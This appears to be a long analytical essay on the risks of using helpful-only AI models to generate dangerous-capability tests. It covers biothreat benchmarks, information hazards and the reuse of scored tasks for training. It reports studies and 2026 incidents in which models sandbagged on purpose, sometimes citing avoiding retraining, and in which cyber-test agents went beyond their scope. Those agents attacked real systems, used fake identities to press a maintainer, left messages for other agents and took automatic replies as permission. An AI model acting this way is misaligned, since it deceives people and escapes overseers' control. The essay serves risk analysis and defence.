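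Most of the models also kept complying with harmful requests when the researchers told them to refuse, though they could follow other instructions given in the same way. The researchers gave these instructions in the system prompt, which an operator sets before a conversation starts.

This is the most serious fault for automated test writing, because an instruction is the easiest way to limit a generator. A tester might tell it to write only harmless proxy tasks, or to keep working details out of the scoring rules. The researchers did not try instructions this narrow, and a model that ignores a general request for caution might still follow a specific one. But a tester should not rely on that without checking. A separate program or person would have to inspect each probe before it enters the archive, and a model inspecting the probe might refuse to read it.

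The two Qwen-based models inherited a fault from their original training. Alibaba's models avoid topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, or answer in the Party's terms, and the researchers counted both as censorship. With written reasoning turned on, the ordinary Qwen3.5 gave censored responses 93.5% of the time, and 72.5% of all its responses were in the Party's terms. The edited copy gave censored responses 96.5% of the time, all of them in the Party's terms. The helpful-only Claude models gave censored responses between 0% and 6.7% of the time. Removing Qwen's refusals therefore replaced missing answers with slanted ones. The same could happen with any subject on which the original developer trained both a refusal and a viewpoint, and a log of refusals would not show it.

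### Training a character as well as compliance

The researchers then trained their own helpful-only models, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They trained them to comply with harmful requests, adding only some mathematics to maintain general ability. Most of the same faults appeared, and misalignment generally grew during training. Training on the same amount of harmless data did not have this effect, so the training to comply was probably the cause.

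The source of the training examples also affected how much misalignment appeared. Another researcher, who had spent a week on similar experiments, reported in a discussion of these results that a model trained to comply in a plain, neutral style became much less misaligned than one trained to comply obediently or enthusiastically.

To fix the faults, the researchers wrote a constitution, a document describing how a well-behaved helpful-only model should act. They trained some models on conversations about the constitution, and others on those conversations plus invented documents based on it. These models still complied with nearly all harmful requests, but they showed less emergent misalignment, rarely disowned their answers and were better at refusing when the system prompt told them to. The Qwen versions also gave fewer censored answers.

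Better obedience to the system prompt matters most for a generator, because it makes the model more likely to follow an instruction to avoid certain content. The researchers had to write this obedience into the constitution, as they did with neutral answers on Chinese politics. A developer who wanted a generator to leave hazardous details out of its scoring rules would presumably have to write that into the constitution too, and then test for it.

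The models still often agreed with deluded users, despite training meant to prevent it, and showed more misalignment when they answered without written reasoning. When asked how they were trained, they sometimes described themselves as ordinary, harmless assistants. They also showed less sympathy to users in distress, though this would matter little in a model used to write tests.

The models trained on the invented documents had the most consistent character, but they sandbagged (underperformed on purpose) significantly more often than the ordinary versions or the other helpful-only models. They sometimes sandbagged even when nobody had given them a goal, and invented one in their written reasoning, such as reaching deployment or avoiding retraining. A tester therefore has to choose between a generator with a more consistent character and one that is less likely to sandbag.

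The researchers also checked whether the training had merely hidden the misalignment until something triggered it. They got the models to answer harmful requests and then asked them questions about seeking power. The models trained on documents gave worrying answers slightly more often than they did without the harmful requests, but far less often than other helpful-only models. Informal searches for other triggers found none that worked consistently. This is encouraging, but a discovery pipeline could send its generator thousands of harmful requests in a row, many more than the researchers tried.

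### Tests of models with safeguards reduced in 2026

Several AI models attacked real outside systems while taking capability tests in 2026. None of them was writing tests, but the incidents still matter for test generation because a pipeline would have an unrestricted model work for many hours with little supervision, and testers have mainly done this with models that take cyber tests.

The most detailed account is the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks in late July. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block help with cyberattacks, and had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. It had not retrained the models, so they kept whatever refusal training their developers had given them.

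In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. According to Scientific American, AISI called this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person without specific instructions. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding.

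The missing filters cannot explain all of this behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to stay within limits on the internet, and no monitoring could stop a run in progress. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though some agents also broke them when they had everything they needed.

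Automatic test writing would make such mistakes more common. Crowd workers who checked Lu and colleagues' tasks judged about 8% unclear or invalid. If a pipeline wrote cyber tasks with a similar error rate, dozens in every thousand could be faulty, and some of those could be impossible to solve. A faulty puzzle wastes a little money, but an agent with attack skills and internet access might respond to a faulty cyber task by looking for a solution outside the test.

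One of AISI's agents also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI had tested these agents separately. In a discovery pipeline, the generator reads earlier entries in the archive at every turn, so the archive would already give it a way to pass on such messages.

OpenAI (2026) gave its own account of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions, both of which used real outside accounts or services to look for a way into the simulated network. It also disclosed a separate case at Irregular, the cyber-testing company, which had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access when a configuration error had left them connected. A made-up target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. OpenAI said safeguards were reduced in both cases, but it specified which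 ones were off for AISI's tests and not for Irregular's. The model at Irregular apparently mistook the site for part of the exercise, so the break-in was more an accident of test design than a sign of a badly behaved model.

Two other incidents that summer are less informative about missing safeguards. In July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cyber tests (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, played no part in the break-in.

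Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during its own cyber tests. Help Net Security attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration that left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. It does not report which safeguards were off in this case or the Hugging Face one, so neither case is good evidence of what removing safeguards does.

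After its own incident, AISI ran a controlled test and published the results on 28 September 2026. It put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack on targets outside the test's scope, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

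This is probably the best evidence so far that a written limit can fail even in a model that has had ordinary safety training. GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. In a fully automated pipeline, every reply is automatic, so a request for permission is a safeguard only if the run stops until a person answers.

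By contrast, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's and OpenAI's findings could both be correct, since ordinary coding work offers far less reason to attack anything than AISI's scenarios do. A discovery pipeline for cyber tests would be closer to AISI's scenarios. Both organisations warn that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so neither set of figures reliably predicts behaviour outside tests.

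AISI has continued to test models without safeguards, but with tighter containment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test, whose results AISI published in December 2026, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. This time the models had no internet access. AISI later found that a setup error had given them more initial access than intended, which made the test easier but exposed no outside system.

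The specialists who set up the tests at AISI and Irregular still made mistakes with instructions and network connections. A pipeline that built its own cyber tests would need to get those settings right thousands of times, and an unrestricted model would choose many of them.

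## What a large set of dangerous tasks reveals

An unrestricted model could generate thousands of test questions about weapons in a few days, along with scoring rules that contain many of the answers. Deleting the answers before sharing the set helps, but a large collection of good questions can be hazardous by itself.

### Questions without answers

A good question contains some of its author's knowledge. The author of an airline pilot exam has to decide what pilots need to know, so someone who has never flown could use the exam as a study plan. Similarly, a question about a particular obstacle in a weapons project shows that the obstacle exists and that a knowledgeable person thought it worth asking about. Beginners often lack this knowledge, because they can't look up a problem they have never heard of.

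The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), by researchers at Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, has 1,010 prompts about bacterial weapons and no answer key. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team began with the whole course of an attack, including parts that involve little biology, such as choosing a target. They divided it into categories, elements and tasks, then listed the questions an attacker might ask to complete each task. These levels help an evaluator see which part of an attack a model assists most, but an attacker who obtained the set could use them as an outline.

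In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe gathering more than 7,000 candidate prompts to fill in the outline. They removed duplicates and kept the prompts that could show whether a model helps more than an ordinary web search. This makes sense for a test, since a model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds little danger. But it also leaves a list of the questions on which an attacker would most need help.

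Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, argue that leaving out the answers lowers the information hazard, and use this to justify naming real high-risk pathogens where many other test sets use milder substitutes. They did not measure the hazard, and their pilot gives some reason for doubt. They gave the prompts to an open-source model under conditions meant to keep refusals low, and it refused only 8.1% of them. Fifteen specialists rated its answers 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy on average. Anyone with the prompts and a similar model could therefore produce a rough answer key quickly.

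The answers averaged only 4.8 out of 10 for completeness, and about 10% of them crossed the lower of the team's two thresholds on a combined risk score. Withholding the answers probably lowers the hazard, but the protection shrinks as freely available models improve. The team also made versions of B3 that replaced each bacterium's name with a placeholder, which removes the most alarming word from a prompt but leaves the outline intact.

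### A student prototype and its four hazardous products

*Biorisk-gym*, the hackathon project from April 2026, also automates the questioning. Three participants built it over a weekend with about $15 of credits for model access. The generator, called the gamemaster, plays an attacker and talks to the subject, and a judge scores each answer.

The team wrote 12 scenarios, two for each of six stages from acquiring expertise to deploying a weapon. Each scenario specifies the stage, the attacker's assumed identity, a fixed first message and a level of difficulty. After the first answer, the gamemaster reads the conversation so far and writes the next message, for six turns in all. The judge gives each answer marks from 1 to 4 for engagement (whether the subject takes part at all), specificity and accuracy, and combines them:

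uplift = engagement × (specificity + accuracy) / 32

The team took the highest score in each conversation, where 1 is full marks, and averaged these scores over the 12 scenarios. The averages were 0.72 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.46 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.05 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The last figure does not fit the formula, which cannot give less than 0.06 if the lowest mark is 1. The judge presumably gave zeros for refusals, since the published average and error would fit eleven scenarios at zero and one at about 0.56. This affects one of the main findings, that 14 of the 36 conversations (39%) reached their highest score later than the first answer. If eleven of Sonnet's conversations never scored above zero, they had no real peak, and the share among the rest is 14 of 25 (56%). Persistent questioning may therefore have mattered more than the team claimed.

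The paper also contradicts itself about which model was the attacker. It says that Claude Haiku 4.5 was gamemaster and judge throughout, but a few lines later it says the team used Llama 3.3 70B because other models refused too often. Both models were also subjects, so one of them was questioning and marking itself. The paper cites research showing that judges favour models from their own family, so its comparison between models would be weak evidence even with more scenarios.

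The team's account of the hazards is more useful than its scores. It identifies four products that could do harm outside the test:

- A scenario specification sets out what an attacker wants, what information they need and in what order, in a form that others can reuse.
- A scoring rubric describes what successful help looks like. The team calls it "essentially a checklist of what to seek and what to provide".
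- A transcript contains whatever harmful material the subject produced, which may include something that nobody had written down before.
- A gamemaster trained to extract dangerous information from models would do the same for a criminal.

The prototype's gamemaster was an ordinary model given instructions, so the fourth hazard is still a prediction. The other three already exist in any pipeline of this type. Deleting the answers addresses the hazards from the rubrics and transcripts, but not the one from the scenarios.

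A better version of the tool would also be more dangerous. The team suggests recording which information helped non-experts in trials and building rubrics from it. It also suggests that specialists map the information an attacker needs and the order in which each piece becomes useful. Both changes would make the scores more meaningful, but each would also produce a document useful to an attacker. The team acknowledges that each technical improvement makes safe deployment harder. It kept its code, test materials, transcripts and results private, and suggested that different products might need different custodians.

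Some testers weaken a rubric on purpose. Reflection, the company behind *Beam*, ran a trial in which people without science training planned a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Nemesys Insights, one of the companies behind B3, built the rubric with outside specialists. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the rubric has 14 indicators, and the specialists left out several key ones so that it would not become an information hazard. A plan that lacked those steps could still earn full marks. Readers know about the omission but can't tell how much it changes the scores.

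### What changes with scale

One reason the B3 team gave for including a prompt was that the information was probably online but might take several hours to find in full. An archive that included answers to such prompts would save readers those hours.

What a reader gains also depends on how well the tasks fit together. Ackerman and colleagues point out that a model could fail 75% of a test and still be dangerous if the 25% it got right gave fairly complete instructions for one task. Ten probes on successive steps could help an attacker more than a thousand unrelated ones. Free search like that of Lu and colleagues tends to produce scattered tasks, whereas a pipeline that starts from a description of a threat produces ordered ones.

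Liu and colleagues recommend ordered sets of tasks for biology tests, because testers can then estimate whether a model could complete a whole pathway to harm. They also want tests to minimize information hazards. These aims conflict because the set that best measures a model's ability to complete the pathway also gives the fullest description of it.

A list of well-known facts can be hazardous if nobody has put them together before. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) advise newcomers to the field on what they can safely talk about. They are comfortable with people discussing that some DNA suppliers screen orders poorly, but would treat a list of those suppliers as an information hazard.

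Success rates may be the most valuable part of an archive to an attacker. Someone without training can get a laboratory protocol from a chatbot but can't tell whether it is right. *Biorisk-gym* describes the same weakness in a poor judge, which would accept a protocol because its steps look reasonable and miss the small errors that make it fail. If an archive recorded that a particular model had passed a particular task, and the scoring was reliable, a beginner would know which answers to trust.

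The B3 team seems to have had something like this in mind. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model in their pilot because it refused so little. They also identified, but did not list, 124 prompts that drew the most dangerous responses. Their published percentage implies a figure nearer 95. Such a list could help attackers choose what to ask as well as help developers decide what to fix first.

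Average scores for whole tests are often public. SecureBio's dashboard shows all of its model scores, covering more than three years and nine companies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the helpful-only versions of two open-weight models, and the competing models OpenAI tested, seemed able to bring together relevant information for all five stages of creating a biological threat.

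The *Beam Model Technical Report* goes further and ranks 13 open-weight models on each of its biology tests, including the task on evading DNA synthesis screening. It also reports how often each model refused a set of high-risk biology requests, and only three refused more than 36% of them. Someone choosing a model to misuse could compare the rankings with the refusal rates, although refusals matter less in a model that anyone can download and alter.

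These averages are probably not very dangerous. They don't show which questions a model got right, and on a test about hazardous human pathogens all 13 models beat the reference score for human experts, so an attacker would gain little by choosing carefully among them. Bakerlee and Alexanian list the published abilities of language models on classic weapons agents as a safe topic. They are more worried about information on whether models can devise new weapons. An archive with a result for every probe would reveal much more than any public ranking, and a discovery pipeline needs those results to choose its next tasks.

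Even a wrong or unanswered question can draw attention to a subject. Bakerlee and Alexanian cite a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons because its enemies were "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply". The email shows that warnings can interest the wrong audience, but not that the group succeeded in producing the weapons.

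A discovery pipeline would draw attention to subjects that few people have considered. Lu and colleagues' novelty filter is harmless when the tasks are about recipes, but in a weapons archive it would push the generator from familiar methods towards neglected ones, for which defenders have probably prepared least. Bakerlee and Alexanian tell discussion groups to avoid brainstorming new ways to cause harm with biology, which is nearly all that an automated pipeline would do.

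Bakerlee and Alexanian also try to estimate the harm of learning about a threat too early. Suppose that a new weapon design accounts for 5% of the catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years, and that it will become widely known in ten years anyway. Disclosing it now exposes the world for 30 years instead of 20, so the risk from that design rises by half. They say this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but half of 5% is 2.5% *of* the total. If the total risk were 10%, early disclosure would add a quarter of a percentage point. That is still a large increase from one idea, and a pipeline might produce many.

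Disclosure can also help defenders, but less so in biology than in computing. A software company can usually fix a flaw once it knows about it. Bakerlee and Alexanian expect biological vulnerabilities to be much harder to fix, and they think many of the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air, would be worth building even without knowing about any particular threat. A leaked archive of biological probes would therefore mostly help attackers.

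### The cost of screening

A tester could try to remove the hazardous tasks from an archive before sharing it. The calculation below uses the price per task that Lu and colleagues reported, and the other figures are illustrative assumptions.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generate 10,000 tasks | $0.10 each | $1,000 |
| Have an expert read every task | 10 minutes each | about 1,670 hours |
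| Count the hazardous tasks | 10% of the set | 1,000 |
| Remove them with an automatic filter | misses 2% | 20 remain |

One specialist working 40 hours a week would need about 42 weeks to read all 10,000 tasks. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $167,000, or 167 times as much as writing them. In the B3 pilot, 15 specialists each rated roughly 200 to 400 answers on five scales. At that load, reading each task once would take 25 to 50 specialists, all of whom would see hazardous material.

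A filter makes the work manageable but introduces errors. Suppose it also flags 10% of the 9,000 harmless tasks. Experts would then have 1,880 flagged tasks to check, which would take about 313 hours. The other 8,120 tasks would include the 20 hazardous ones the filter missed, or about one in 400. An expert who spent 83 hours checking a random sample of 500 unflagged tasks would have roughly a 30% chance of finding no hazardous ones, and the tester might conclude that all the unflagged tasks were harmless.

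A 2% miss rate may also be optimistic. If a filter did no better than the strictest setup in Wintermute and colleagues' tests, which refused 62% of the concealed hazards, 380 hazardous tasks would remain instead of 20. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* adapted the same tasks to test safety filters alone and reached the conclusion in its title. LatchBio is a vendor that helped write the benchmark, so others should check the result. The comparison with these tests is also harsh, because Wintermute and colleagues hid their hazards on purpose, and a generator would have no particular reason to.

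The tasks that get through the filter would probably not be a random selection. A filter trained on known dangers will tend to catch well-known pathogens and miss unfamiliar ideas in ordinary language, so the 20 tasks it misses could be more dangerous on average than the 980 it removes. A filter that reads one task at a time will also miss groups of tasks that are harmless separately but describe a pathway together. Somebody has to read the whole set to catch those, and a person who gets through six tasks an hour for most of a year may not notice that two tasks read months apart belong to the same pathway.

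### Objections

Much of the information is already public, and an outline that only names stages and risk categories gives an attacker nothing new. OpenAI names its five stages in a published document, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a taxonomy of biological safety tests. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can design hazardous mutations, takes its eight risk categories from sources such as the Biological Weapons Convention, World Health Organization guidelines, US executive orders and the EU AI Act.

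*DRYLAB-Bench* started from the categories, and two experts in computational biology led the work of turning them into scenarios, with language models as assistants. Most of the hazard probably comes from that work, which a discovery pipeline would automate. Ackerman and colleagues accept that a model that merely repeats public information is unlikely to change what attackers can do, but they add that it would still help if it found or combined the information much faster than a person could. An archive of dangerous tasks would also help attackers if it let them find or combine public information much faster.

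Many generated tasks would probably also be wrong or shallow. *Biorisk-gym* says that a gamemaster without real expertise will ask for information that "sounds dangerous but isn't load-bearing", and miss the practical details that decide whether an attempt works. An archive full of such questions might even waste an attacker's time. This is a good reason not to panic over today's prototypes, but it offers little reassurance about useful test sets, because a tester would have to remove the shallow tasks before the set could measure anything, leaving the ones an attacker wants.

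Beam's influenza trial is better evidence that information alone may not be enough. Twenty people each had five hours to produce a plan with one capable open-weight model, either Beam or Kimi K3, and 17 of them scored zero, even though the models scored well on written tests about hazardous pathogens. The trial doesn't show whether the 17 lacked the right questions, which a leaked archive could supply, or something that no list of questions would provide.

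Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge safety tests. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined eight AI developers and found no published information about biological risk tests from four of them. The others often left out details needed to interpret the results. For example, Anthropic compared people using Claude Opus 4 with a group using only the internet, which scored 25%. It set one threshold at five times that score, or 125%, but did not say whether scores could go above 100%.

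Ho and Berg accept that developers have good reasons to hide some things, but doubt that information hazards explain all of the omissions. Telling readers the range of possible scores would not help anyone build a weapon. They also note that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since a bad result brings extra restrictions. Their objection is strong where a developer withholds its methods, but much weaker where it withholds the probes themselves. The B3 team's decision to hide a model's name is harder to judge, because it makes a compliant model more difficult for an attacker to find but also prevents outsiders from checking the result or pressing the developer to fix the problem.

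### Measuring the hazard of a question

There seems to be no published measurement of how much a reader could learn from dangerous questions alone. Researchers have sorted biological questions by risk, but for other purposes. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models refuse the most dangerous requests and still answer ordinary scientific ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes three levels of risk that guide which requests a model should answer. A request can belong in the highest level without revealing anything to its reader.

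*BioShield* (2026), a proposed filter for biology models, comes a little closer by giving each type of query a harm score from 1, for the ordinary questions a doctor asks a patient, to 5, for requests about changing the genetic code of biological agents. But a vague question and a very detailed one of the same type get the same score, even though the detail is what an attacker would learn from.

Researchers could safely measure how much expert questions help by using a harmless task, such as planning a difficult but benign laboratory procedure. All participants would have the same chatbot and the same amount of time, and half would also receive a list of expert questions without answers. Specialists would mark the plans without knowing who had the list, and researchers would then compare the two groups' marks. Beam's trial suggests that such a study would need far more than 20 people. One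 participant in that trial scored 56 points, about 85% of the total for a group of ten, and a result like that can hide any real difference between groups.

A cheaper version would use AI agents as the participants, with and without the list. Testers could run it hundreds of times. But models already know much of what an expert would ask, so the result would probably understate how much the list would help a beginner.

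## How a discovery pipeline could be misused

Anyone with a working pipeline can make a new archive instead of stealing an existing one. They can generate tasks on any subject and run them on any model they can access. This would show them which harmful tasks those models already help with. They could also train a model on the scored tasks to make it better at them.

### Surveying the available models

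Lu and colleagues showed that one archive can test several models. They gave Llama 3 8B, a much smaller open-weight model, the task families that GPT-4o had written for itself, with the same instructions and scoring. The smaller model did far worse on tasks with many steps, though the gap was narrower in creative writing. Once an archive exists, the only cost of testing another model is running and scoring the tasks. The program can also write a report on each model's strengths and failures by topic, which would help a developer fix faults before release but could also help someone planning an attack choose a model.

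Researchers already make such comparisons in dangerous fields. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 commercial models on chemical and biological danger because regulators could not tell which posed the greater risk. It measured how much hazardous knowledge each model had, how well it resisted persistent requests, and how usable its harmful answers were. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. The usability of harmful answers varied much less, staying within 8.6 points over 41 months of releases. The resistance measure would therefore be the most informative for someone choosing a model to misuse.

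The automatic judge in *FUSE* gave scores 23.8 points higher than three human experts did on resistance and 18.4 points higher on harm, on a 100-point scale. It put the results in roughly the same order as the experts did (correlations of 0.78 and 0.63), so Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models. An attacker also needs only a ranking, so a judge too inaccurate for a safety decision could still be good enough to pick the most compliant model.

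Surveying a commercial model is conspicuous because the attacker must send the provider a long series of alarming requests. The provider can close the account, and its filters may block many of the requests. In Jin and colleagues' tests, filtering around one model silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests. An open-weight model on the attacker's own computer lacks these protections. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this as a reason that misuse testing is especially important before an open-weight release.

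### From test to training environment

A survey finds abilities that a model already has. Training can add to them, and an automatic test supplies much of what the training needs. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a numerical reward for its results:

1. A program gives the model a task and collects several attempts.
2. A scoring rule gives each attempt a mark, which serves as the reward.
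3. A training program adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.
4. The program moves on to another task and repeats the process, often many thousands of times.

Somebody with access to a model's weights can also use a capability test's tasks and scoring rules to train it. Lu and colleagues suggest that generated tasks could give models new challenges to learn from and might lead to self-improvement, though they had general abilities in mind.

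Test developers already plan for their tests to be used in both testing and training. *ExploitBench* (2026), which tests how far AI agents can get in attacking software flaws, notes that developers increasingly use capability benchmarks as a source of training rewards. Like *CVE-Factory*, it allows the same set-up to be used for both purposes.

A discovery pipeline would also help find training tasks of suitable difficulty. A model learns little from a task that it always fails, because no attempt earns a reward. If it succeeds 1% of the time, five attempts have a 95% chance of all failing (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95), compared with 33% if it succeeds 20% of the time. Lu and colleagues' generator can adjust the difficulty of its drafts, so it could keep supplying tasks that the model sometimes solves.

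Faulty scoring would do more damage in training than in testing. Suppose an automatic judge passes every right answer and one in ten wrong answers, and the model is right 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would pass 20 right and 98 wrong, so 83% of the rewards would go to wrong answers. The model would mostly learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. Anyone using an automatic judge to train a model on hard biology questions would face this problem and need experts to notice it.

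Attacks on software are easier to score than biological tasks because a program can check whether the attack worked. A program can also check a DNA sequence against a known target, but not whether a beginner will keep a cell culture alive. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which estimates how exposed different occupations are to this kind of training, assumes that it works best where a computer can simulate the task and verify the result. On that reasoning, cyber pipelines are the more immediate concern.

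### The reversed drug-discovery model

The best-known example of someone reversing a safety score involves Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used a program called MegaSyn to propose new medicines. A score guided the program's search by rewarding predicted activity against a disease and penalising predicted toxicity. In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how others might misuse such technology. To test this, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues set the program to reward toxicity instead.

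In less than six hours on the company's own server, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, although the training data had not contained these nerve agents. Many of the new molecules were predicted to be more toxic than known weapons. Urbina told a reporter that the run had felt much like the company's normal work, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

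The toxicity figures were predictions, and nobody made or tested the molecules. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the program, but did not show that its new molecules were poisonous.

Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, replied that the reversal was trivial and that computational chemists had long known it was possible. He thought the practical danger was very low. A predicted toxicity does not show whether anyone can make a molecule cheaply, or whether it would be stable enough to use as a weapon. Existing nerve agents are lethal enough that he saw little reason for anyone to want a new one. He also worried that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hindered honest researchers without stopping a determined state.

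These are strong arguments about chemical weapons, but they don't all apply to test pipelines. Making a molecule is a separate and difficult step after designing it, whereas a working software attack doesn't need to be manufactured. The company also had to reverse what its program rewarded. A dangerous capability evaluation already gives a higher score when the model does something harmful, so someone misusing a test pipeline would only have to train on that score.

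The researchers withheld details of their method, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins lists the attention that followed, including meetings with government agencies and a call from the FBI. He says publication got more people to discuss the risk, but asks, "should it have even happened?" He now recommends weighing benefits and risks before starting such work, and deciding in advance whether and how to share the results.

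### OpenAI's attempt at the worst case

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* provides the most direct evidence on training for dangerous abilities. In 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI studied what a capable attacker could turn it into. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. Its researchers removed the model's refusals, then used reinforcement learning to improve it in biology and cybersecurity.

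Some of the training material started out as tests. For biology, the researchers used several public question sets, including parts of WMDP. They also had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into published laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. In doing so, o3 acted as a small-scale test generator, because it produced both the problems and their answers. For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 competition puzzles that require breaking into a system or decoding something, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

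The model improved substantially on many of the biology tests. On one set of questions about creating a biological threat, the released version scored zero because it always refused, while the trained version exceeded the human expert reference score of about 20%. But the researchers attributed most of the biology gains to the lack of refusals and to web browsing, so practice on scored tasks seems to have added less. The trained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had built the o3 exercises for that skill.

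After the cyber training, scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither version completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and giving up too early.

The trained model was roughly as capable as o3 on SecureBio's biology tests and weaker on most of OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "High" risk threshold in either field. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI released the ordinary model and kept the trained versions private.

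The study suggests that a few hundred scored tasks won't turn an ordinary model into an expert attacker, but it is less clear what several thousand good ones would do. The researchers thought they might have underestimated the model's potential because their training sets were small and lacked variety. A discovery pipeline would supply more tasks, if their quality held up. However, most attackers would not have OpenAI's training software.

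The result is also from August 2025, and agents have since improved on the general weaknesses that limited the cyber training. In AISI's 2026 tests, models took control of whole simulated networks. A newer model that can already work steadily for hours might gain much more from specialised practice. OpenAI's researchers warned that even small open-weight models could reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. No comparable study of a 2026 model seems to be public.

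### Would it help anyone in a laboratory?

High scores on biology tests matter less if people cannot turn a model's answers into results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether they can. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

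The main measure was whether people completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

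There were some signs that the models helped. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through nearly every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

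The trial had too few successes to settle the question. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were novices, the models date from mid-2025, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be appropriate as a worst-case estimate. Trained biologists, who can spot a bad answer, might gain more.

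The trial also didn't test either of the misuses described here. Nobody had trained the models on the tasks, and participants had no scores showing which model to trust for each question. Such scores might have helped with the DNA assembly, where wrong answers were common and a computer can verify many correct answers. They would have helped less with skills that people learned from watching videos.

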